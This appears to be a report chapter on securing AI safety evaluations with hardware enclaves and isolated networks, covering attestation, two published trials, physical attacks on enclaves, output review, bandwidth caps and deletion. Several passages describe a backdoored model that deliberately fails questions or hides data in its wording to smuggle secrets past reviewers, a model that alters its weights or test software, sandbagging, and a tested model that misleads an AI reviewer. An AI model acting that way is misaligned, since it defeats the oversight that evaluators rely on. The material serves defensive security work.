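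A safety test is harder to inspect than a general-purpose loader because the developer may want to hide parts of its inference code and the evaluator may want to hide how it marks the answers. Trask and colleagues propose that each side redact the secret parts and let software confirm that the hidden code calls only functions from an approved list. The list would include adding two tensors but not opening a network connection. The evaluator would learn that the developer's hidden code can't send the test questions anywhere, without learning how the model works.

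The evaluator can't tell from this which model it is testing. The developer could load a better-behaved checkpoint than the one it sells, and the evaluator can't look at the weights to check. The approved software should therefore hash the weights as it loads them and give the evaluator the hash. The evaluator can later require the developer to show that the model it sells has the same hash.

### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

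The first of two published trials took place in 2024 between Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran it with the program PySyft. Nothing in the trial was secret. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for an Anthropic model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions.

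*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the procedure. Each organisation set up a server holding its real file and a made-up version in the same format. A researcher wrote the test code using only the made-up versions, then submitted it with rules for how the code could use the real files and who would get the results. Staff at both organisations read and approved the code. An enclave on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, then received the real files over encrypted connections, ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

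Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took 71 seconds of that, about 4%. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, put the running time at under two hours once the model and dataset were in place, which is less precise but consistent with the 71 seconds.

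The trial rehearsed how two organisations reach agreement, and the result was encouraging. It was a much weaker test of security, because nobody had anything to lose. The institute's researcher could see the model's whole design, which would be unacceptable for a secret model, and Anthropic could read the test code. The trial put only five questions to a tiny model, so it gives little indication of how long a full evaluation would take. Participants found the technical detail overwhelming and asked for something like a web browser's padlock icon, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates.

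### The 2026 trial with Gemini

The next trial used real secrets. Google DeepMind announced it on 27 August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), which describes it as the first double-blind test of a proprietary frontier-class model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller ones.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, two evaluators took part, first AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI used reserve prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute wrote its own prompts to draw out content that would be harmful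 in Singapore.

Both tests ran on Google's cloud. AVERI's test used a single H100 and an Intel processor with encrypted memory. Google streamed the weights into the enclave, and AVERI sent encrypted prompts. AVERI's staff then decrypted the model's answers and graded them. OpenMined reports that Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers, and that neither evaluator saw the weights.

Trask and colleagues report no scores, so their paper is evidence that the method can run a test but not evidence about Gemini's safety. They write that the enclave slows computation by less than 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post, and they give no measurement from the trial. Legal agreements and code review delayed the trial more than the hardware did.

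The setup had known security gaps. Some of Google's code ran without AVERI being able to inspect it or restrict it to approved functions, because rewriting Gemini's software to use only open-source components would have taken too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google publishes the source code and expected measurements of the operating system, but outsiders can't reproduce the exact files because the build process uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

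These gaps matter more in combination because Google owned the model, ran the data centre, supplied the operating system and took part in verification. AVERI therefore had to trust Google's uninspected code with the prompts it was trying to hide from Google. The arrangement was still clearly better than sending the prompts to an ordinary Google server, where an engineer could easily have left them in a log by accident. Getting them out of the enclave would probably have taken deliberate effort.

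Model size is the other obstacle. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a 2 TB model would need at least 25 of them to hold the weights. Every GPU would have to pass attestation, and the connections between them would need encryption. Even then, the timing of messages between GPUs might reveal something about the model's design. Trask and colleagues name linked machines as their next step. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the security of connections between GPUs out of their paper.

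Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help with dangerous models, since if a model tried to alter its weights or its test software, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt immediately. The mechanism they describe doesn't do this, because it measures software only as it loads. They warn elsewhere that an administrator who could log in might change the code after the enclave had issued its signed hash. A model that took over a running program could presumably do the same.

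### Attacks by people who can touch the machine

Enclaves are most vulnerable to attackers who have physical access and the right equipment. In 2025, several university teams placed small, inexpensive devices between a server's processor and its memory chips, where they could observe or alter the encrypted data passing through. If a program writes the same data to the same memory location twice, the encryption produces the same result both times, so an attacker who records enough of it can look for patterns and work out secrets.

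One of these attacks, TEE.fail, used equipment costing less than $1,000. It worked against Intel's and AMD's current enclave technologies, the kinds used in the Gemini and GPT-2 trials, and in some cases extracted the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can produce a valid attestation for an unprotected computer. A key service that accepted the attestation would send the attacker the key that decrypts the weights.

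Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to prevent attacks that require physical access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND's recommendations for its top two security levels call for enclaves with protection against physical attacks. Since the manufacturers say the chips alone don't provide this protection, anyone securing frontier weights to those levels must add it with guards, locked racks and tamper-evident seals.

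A physical attack threatens the evaluator's questions if the machine is in the developer's data centre, and the developer's weights if it is at the evaluator's site. A neutral data centre protects both sides better if they trust its staff. The developer can also configure its key service to accept only particular chips that both sides have inspected, so that a signing key stolen from another machine is useless.

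### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that sells enclave software, published an open standard for deciding when a machine may unlock a model. Its Weight Custody Manifest identifies the weights and lists the conditions for releasing the key, including the approved software measurements and whether the GPU must also supply an attestation. An ordinary transfer manifest lists only files and their hashes. The developer and the custodian, the organisation that runs the key service, both sign the Weight Custody Manifest.

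Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, demonstrates how a key service can check software measurements before releasing a key in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The service released the key for a request with an approved measurement and withheld it for one with a different measurement, which represented altered software. The demonstration was a simulation that used made-up attestations and a placeholder key, without loading any weights or using an enclave.

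The standard's public test suite has similar limits. Its 91 checks use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in commercial clouds. Pogorelec notes that even on real hardware, a valid signature can't show whether the signing key is still inside the chip or an attacker has extracted it.

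The renewal rule is the most useful part for a safety tester. The enclave must renew its permission at set intervals, and if it misses a renewal, it must stop running the model and erase the key. A developer could use this to enforce the end date in the transfer record. On an ordinary isolated network, enforcement depends on somebody remembering to switch the model off. Siddique cautions that a program can mark a key as erased without removing it from memory. The rule also needs a reliable clock, since an operator who could turn the clock back might keep the model running past its deadline.

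### Compared with an isolated network

An isolated network depends mostly on people and buildings, and a hardware enclave mostly on chips and code:

| | Isolated network run by the evaluator | Hardware enclave |
|---|---|---|
| The developer must trust | The evaluator's staff and physical security | The chip manufacturers, the approved code and anyone who can touch the machine |
| The evaluator must trust | The developer to have sent the right model, which it can partly check | The same manufacturers, code and people, and the developer's choice of a model it can't see |
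| Containing a hostile model | Strong, because there is no connection out | Depends on the restrictions in the software |
| Changing the test midway | Easy | Both sides must approve the new code |
| Ending access | Someone must erase every copy | The chip destroys the memory key at shutdown |

Enclaves also keep the operator from seeing what is going on inside, which is a drawback when the model might attack its surroundings. The evaluator has to build its monitoring into the approved software, because it can't attach a debugger when the model does something strange.

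Putting the enclave on an isolated network would combine the two kinds of protection, but neither trial tested this. Both ran in commercial clouds and used attestation services belonging to Microsoft, NVIDIA or Google, which an isolated network can't reach.

Checking an attestation is only a calculation, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues point out that anyone the parties trust could run the verification service. Staff could bring in the verification software, the manufacturers' certificates, the expected measurements and a recent list of revoked keys. The developer could send an employee with a small key server that holds the decryption key for the weights. The employee would connect the server to the isolated network, let it check the enclave and release the key, then disconnect it and lock it in a safe. If the network is classified, the server could probably never leave the building,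 so the developer should plan on not getting it back.

If the developer won't send a key server, people can carry the messages instead. The developer supplies a nonce, and staff enter it on the isolated network. The enclave produces its report, which reviewers inspect and carry out on a disc. The developer checks the report and encrypts the data key so that only that enclave can read it, and staff carry the encrypted key back in. Nobody along the way can use the key. The enclave has to keep running until the exchange is finished, because a restart, such as after a power cut, would erase its temporary private key and staff would have to start again.

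The Weight Custody Manifest's renewal rule would soon make carrying messages by hand impractical unless the renewal interval was long. A key server on the isolated network could handle renewals automatically, but it would have to stay connected, so the developer could no longer protect it by keeping it in a safe.

Revocation lists go out of date here too. If somebody discovers a flaw in the processor during a three-month evaluation, an isolated machine will keep accepting the flawed version until staff bring in a new list. An outside attacker would still have no network path to the machine, but the evaluator's staff would be working beside it, and they are the people the developer wanted the enclave to keep out. A developer worried about physical attacks could ask to seal the server's case, have its own employee present whenever anyone opens the rack, and inspect the seals before each release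 of the key.

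## Taking results out and disposing of what stays

Someone has to take the results out of any kind of enclave. A final score may be only two digits long, but a transcript, the full record of the test's questions and the model's answers, can contain secret questions, instructions for making a weapon, or data that a compromised model has hidden in ordinary sentences. The checks on incoming files are little help here because they mostly screen for harmful code, and weapon instructions in plain text contain none.

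### How much each output can carry

The evaluator can rank outputs by how much information each could hold if someone used it to smuggle out a secret.

| Output | Most it can carry | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit | Whether the model has a dangerous ability |
| Average score, to the nearest percent | About 7 bits | How strong that ability is |
| Scores on 1,000 separate questions | 125 bytes | Which topics the model knows, or a short hidden message |
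| 10,000 transcripts of 50 kB | 500 MB | Test questions, hazardous answers, hidden data |
| Activations for one 50 kB transcript | About 20 GB | Details of the model's design and, in quantity, some of its weights |

A rounded average carries up to 7 bits because it has 101 possible values. Separate scores carry more because a backdoored model could fail some questions on purpose, encoding a message in the pattern of right and wrong answers. A 125-byte message is long enough to hold a short test question. Shuffling the scores before release would destroy the message.

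The figure for activations assumes a model with 100 layers that each produce 8,192 numbers per token, at 2 bytes per number. That is 1.6 MB per token, and a 50 kB transcript has about 12,500 tokens.

Small outputs can still be sensitive. If a model passes a test of bioweapons knowledge, a thief who learns that single bit knows which model to steal. Somebody has to decide who may see each result, however short it is.

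### How health-data facilities check results

Secure health-data facilities have years of experience with a similar problem. Researchers analyse patients' records inside the facility and take out only results that somebody has checked. OpenSAFELY, a British platform run by the Bennett Institute in Oxford, doesn't let researchers see the raw records.

The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) describes how files are checked before release. Researchers first check their own files, then fill in a form explaining what each file shows and what they have done to protect patients. Two trained checkers, who have passed an exam, grade every file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected. The files leave only when both have approved them. OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* specifies that the two checkers work independently and aim to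 reply within five working days.

OpenSAFELY's *Requesting release of research outputs* also limits submitted files to 16 MB and tables to 5,000 rows, and accepts only a few simple formats unless a researcher makes a case for another. Researchers may request error logs only in exceptional circumstances, after deleting any data they don't need. An evaluator should copy this rule, because an error log may include the test question that caused the crash. Researchers may not describe unreleased results aloud, copy them onto paper or let anyone look over their shoulder.

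The Northern Ireland service HBS (2026) rejects results that aren't easy to understand, even if they might be harmless. An evaluator following this rule would hold back any transcript with a passage the reviewer can't read, such as a long string of random-looking letters.

Checking outputs is manageable when they are small. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022, with a median of five files each. Checkers answered 91% of them within a week. In a sample of 75 requests, about 55% of reviews took less than 10 minutes and about 95% took less than 30. These figures don't show how often two trained people approve something they should have stopped. An evaluator could measure this by slipping a few forbidden items into the files it gives its own reviewers.

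UK Biobank, which holds health data on 500,000 volunteers, shows what can happen without such a check. Its rules barred researchers from downloading participants' data from its online platform, and technical controls restricted downloads, but nobody screened the files that researchers took out as results. In April 2026, UK Biobank learned that participants' data, with names and other direct identifiers removed, was on sale on a Chinese shopping site. UK Biobank (2026) traced three listings to approved projects, and in two of them the person responsible had used a registered colleague's account. It believes that nobody bought the data. It closed the platform until it could check outputs. SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* later reported plans for a phased reopening with manual checks.

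UK Biobank estimated that checking results by hand would take about 80 full-time staff, because nearly 5,000 researchers use the platform each month. A safety evaluation with a dozen testers is small enough that its results should be checked by hand, but the evaluator needs equipment that enforces the check. At the time of the research in *The challenges of replication*, Greater Manchester's health-record facility required a second analyst to look at all results before export but relied on training alone to ensure this.

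### A release procedure for each output

An evaluator could adapt these practices as follows. The numbers are only a starting point, and the two owners should agree on their own figures before the test begins.

| Output | Format and size limit | Human review | Normal recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | One word from an agreed list, 1 kB | One reviewer | Both owners, who may agree to publish it |
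| Aggregate scores | Whole percentages, at least 10 questions per category, 10 kB | Two reviewers | Both owners, who may agree to publish them |
| Per-question scores | A table of random question numbers and scores, 1 MB | Two reviewers, who also check that nobody can match the numbers to questions | A few named staff |
| Transcripts | Plain text, no more than 20 at a time, 1 MB | Two reviewers read every word, and at least one knows the subject | Named staff on a system approved for hazardous or secret material |
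| Activations | Summary statistics only, 1 MB | A specialist from each side | Usually nobody outside the enclave |

A tester first lists the files and explains what is in them. A simple program rejects anything that breaks the format or size rules, and the reviewers then read what remains. *Operations in Output checking*, which summarises good-practice guidelines for health data, recommends that two people check results one after the other and that one person check code. OpenSAFELY's independent checks seem safer for transcripts, because a second reviewer who knows that the first approved a file may read it less carefully. Test code should also have two reviewers, since it may contain secret questions.

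The next step is to decide whether the result is classified. On a government network, only an official with the right authority can decide that it is unclassified, and that official has to consider it together with everything already released. For example, if the evaluator reports that a model answered 612 of 1,000 questions correctly, then drops one faulty question and reports 611 of 999, anyone who knows which question was dropped can work out that the model had answered it correctly. OpenSAFELY warns researchers that rerunning an analysis can cause the same problem, and suggests rounding all results. In this example, both scores round to 61%.

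Staff then write the approved files to a new disc or send them through an outgoing diode. The log should record each file's hash, the people who requested and approved it, the recipient and the date. The research platform described in *E-Research Institutional Cloud Architecture (ERICA)* also keeps a full copy of every file that leaves. An evaluator should do this too, because a file's contents can't be recovered from its hash.

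### Limiting how fast data can leave

Reviewers can be careless, and an intruder may bypass them. As a backstop, the SL5 draft includes a physical limit on data leaving the zone that holds the weights, which Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce.

The time a thief would need is easy to calculate:

days to copy the model = size of the smallest useful copy ÷ daily limit

A limit of 1 GB a day is about 93 kilobits per second. At that speed, copying out 2 TB of weights would take 2,000 days. A thief could cut this to 500 days by rounding the weights from 16 bits to 4, as many developers do for ordinary use. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed a small model 16-fold with little loss and suggest that 100-fold may be possible for larger ones. The higher figure is an extrapolation, but a developer setting a limit should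 assume that thieves will get better at compression.

| Copy of a 2 TB model | Size | Time at 1 GB a day | Time at 5 MB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 2 TB | 2,000 days | About 1,100 years |
| A quarter of the size | 500 GB | 500 days | About 270 years |
| One-sixteenth | 125 GB | 125 days | About 68 years |
| One-hundredth | 20 GB | 20 days | About 11 years |

At 1 GB a day, the smallest of these copies could be transferred out during a 30-day evaluation, but at 5 MB a day the model would be obsolete before the transfer finished.

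The lower limit makes transcripts much slower to export. 10,000 transcripts of 50 kB each total 500 MB, which takes half a day to export at 1 GB a day but 100 days at 5 MB a day. A table of scores for 10,000 questions is about 1 MB, so it can still be exported in a few hours at the lower limit. Thiergart and colleagues say the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If they aren't, the organisation needs other controls. An evaluator that exports only scores easily meets this condition, but one that wants to export activations doesn't, because the activations from 100 transcripts would take up as much space as the whole model.

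The draft standard suggests shrinking the outputs before they leave the enclave, for example by combining results or removing the model's "thinking", the reasoning it writes before its final answer. In a safety test, that reasoning may be the best evidence of whether the model was trying to deceive, so it makes more sense to keep it inside and let reviewers read it there.

Compression can also help the defender. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that text generally compresses better than weights, so a developer can lower the limit without cutting off legitimate answers. Compressed text is unreadable, so the software should compress transcripts only after reviewers approve them.

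At least one developer uses a version of this limit. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict data leaving the systems that hold its weights. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, its security systems can block suspicious traffic when unusually heavy network use suggests a theft. Anthropic expected to eventually lower the limits enough to make it very difficult to steal a model before anyone noticed. It gave no figures, and a company that serves millions of customers can't restrict its traffic nearly as tightly as an evaluator that sends out one table a day.

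An enclave with no outgoing link can set a similar limit by using low-capacity discs. A CD holds about 700 MB, so 2 TB would fill more than 2,800 CDs, which a guard would notice. But 20 GB would fit on 29, so staff should number the blank discs and account for every one. The evaluator should also test the limit before the model arrives by trying to send out a large dummy file.

Since the cap can't stop small secrets such as test questions from leaking, human review is still the main protection for them, and reviewers' time limits how much can be taken out long before bandwidth does. A 50 kB transcript is about 8,000 words, which takes roughly half an hour to read. If two people each read all 10,000 transcripts, they would need more than 10,000 hours in total, or about five years of one person's working time.

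Evaluators will therefore want software to do some of the reading. In *ReLEAF* (2026), a prototype for sharing private data with researchers, an AI reviewer can approve an output, reject it or answer "unsure". Transcripts are harder to review because they are written by the model under test, which may be more capable than the AI reviewer and may have reason to mislead it. It would be safer to let the AI reviewer reject transcripts but require a person's approval for any release. Evaluators can avoid most of this problem by exporting fewer transcripts, such as 20 instead of 10,000.

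Even careful readers can miss data hidden in a model's choice of words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that reruns the model to see whether it would have chosen the same words. For one 30-billion-parameter model, this cut the room for hidden data in the output to less than 0.5%. The check catches an intruder who has tampered with the software that runs the model, but not a model trained to hide secrets in its answers, because the rerun would produce the same words.

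### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning also produces an altered copy of the weights. Health-data facilities worry about trained models because a model can memorise some of its training records, which an outsider might later extract. Their policies differ a lot. UK LLC, which holds data from long-running British health studies, doesn't allow researchers to bring AI models in or take them out. HIC Services' *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* describes a facility that considers requests. The facility first assesses the risks and paperwork, then examines the model itself, and reserves the right to refuse.

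*How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a middle course, with a framework of 28 recommendations that cover a project from design to release. Each recommendation is assigned to a particular role. The framework sorts projects into tiers according to how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do. Possible precautions include attacking the model before release to see what information it reveals, and letting outsiders query it without giving them a copy. Checking such models is "very much a specialist activity", according to *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*.

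For a safety evaluation, UK LLC's ban is the better rule. A model fine-tuned on secret questions about nerve agents combines the developer's weights with the evaluator's questions, and the training may also have removed the model's safeguards. The evaluator can report the model's score and then destroy the model. The ban should also cover LoRA adapters, which store the fine-tuning changes in a separate file that can be small enough to pass under a bandwidth limit.

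### Enough detail to fix the model and trust the result

To act on a failed test, a developer needs to know what the model was asked, what it answered and, ideally, how often it gave that answer. Hurel and colleagues worry about developers withholding information that evaluators need, but when results leave an enclave, the evaluator withholds details from the developer.

One solution is for a few of the developer's staff to read the transcripts inside the enclave. For a classified test they will need security clearances, and they can't take notes home. They will also remember some of the questions, so the evaluator should treat those questions as used. Showing 20 questions out of 1,000 uses up only 2% of the test, and the evaluator can write replacements.

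The evaluator can also write new examples that expose the same weakness without including the secret material. For example, if the model reveals dangerous chemistry whenever someone asks for it as a story, asking for a story about picking a lock may trigger the same failure. The evaluator should confirm in the enclave that the substitute triggers the problem before the developer studies it on its own computers. The evaluator should then rerun the secret questions on the repaired model, because the developer might have fixed only the example.

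Outsiders have to trust a result with much less to go on, and sometimes with nothing, since the published account of the Gemini trial gave no scores. The evaluator can usually release the number of questions, the general topic, the checkpoint's hash and the margin of error without exposing a question. For a model that answers a proportion *p* of *n* questions correctly:

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

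A score of 612 correct answers out of 1,000 has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. That margin covers only chance in the evaluator's choice of questions, not badly written questions or sandbagging by the model.

The evaluator can also publish a hash of the complete test records on the day it announces the result. Years later, an auditor with the right clearance could compare the records with that hash and confirm that nobody had changed them, although the hash can't show that the records were accurate when they were hashed. The evaluator should add a long random number to the records before hashing them, because someone could otherwise guess the contents of a very short file and check the guess against the hash.

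### Erasing and destroying the copies

When the test is over, the evaluator has to dispose of every copy it isn't allowed to keep under the signed record. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, revised in September 2025, distinguishes three methods. Clearing overwrites the parts of a drive that ordinary commands can reach, which defeats simple recovery software. Purging makes the data unrecoverable even in a well-equipped laboratory but may leave the drive usable. Destroying the drive, for example by shredding or melting it, makes the data unrecoverable and the drive unusable.

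Clearing a drive isn't enough for secret weights. A solid-state drive also writes to spare areas that the computer can't see, so old data may survive there after someone overwrites the whole visible drive. The evaluator should purge drives it plans to reuse in the same enclave and destroy the rest, including any that aren't allowed to leave a classified network.

Deleting an encryption key can count as purging, and it is quick because destroying 32 bytes makes 2 TB unreadable. But it works only if the weights were never on the drive in readable form and nobody has another copy of the key. Software may write decrypted weights to a temporary file to speed up loading, and the staging area needs a readable copy for inspection, so staff should turn on encryption for every drive before the package arrives. The developer also has to delete its own copy of the key that protected the delivery, or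 somebody who steals that key could still read a lost delivery drive.

Staff need to deal with saved activations and any failed drives kept during the test, as well as the copies that the signed record covers. Powering off the servers and GPUs clears their working memory. If the evaluator keeps a checkpoint for repeat tests, the two owners should sign a new end date for that copy.

### What proof of deletion can show

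For each drive, the evaluator can give the developer a certificate with the serial number, the method, the date and the signatures of two witnesses. The developer can compare the serial numbers with the custody log and send someone to watch. This is good evidence that those drives no longer hold the weights, but it can't prove that nobody copied the weights earlier, because copying a file leaves no trace in it.

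UK Biobank's older data shows the difficulty. Until 2024, approved researchers could download much of it to their own computers under a contract that required them to delete it when their project ended. According to an expert comment published by the Science Media Centre, about 700 institutions had yet to confirm that they had done so, and audits can't account for copies that have already leaked online. UK Biobank now plans to collect confirmations and audit some of them, selected by risk. Audits can find forgotten copies on university servers but are unlikely to find those on drives kept at home.

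An enclave can do better because the evaluator controls copying from the start. If staff number every drive on arrival, log every copy and keep personal devices out of the room, the certificates can cover every known copy. The outbound limit adds evidence about unknown copies. If 150 MB left over the link in 30 days and the smallest useful copy is 20 GB, nobody took a useful copy out over the link. Someone could still have carried out a drive, so the evaluator also needs records of searches at the door.

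The developer can prepare for a leak by putting a forensic watermark in the weights, a hidden pattern that identifies a particular copy. Brown and colleagues considered this the most promising of the defences they tested, because it is cheap and reasonably hard to remove. If a stolen model later appeared online, the mark could show whether it came from the evaluator's copy. The developer has to add the mark before computing the hashes for the manifest, and should check that the marked copy's outputs still match the reference answers.
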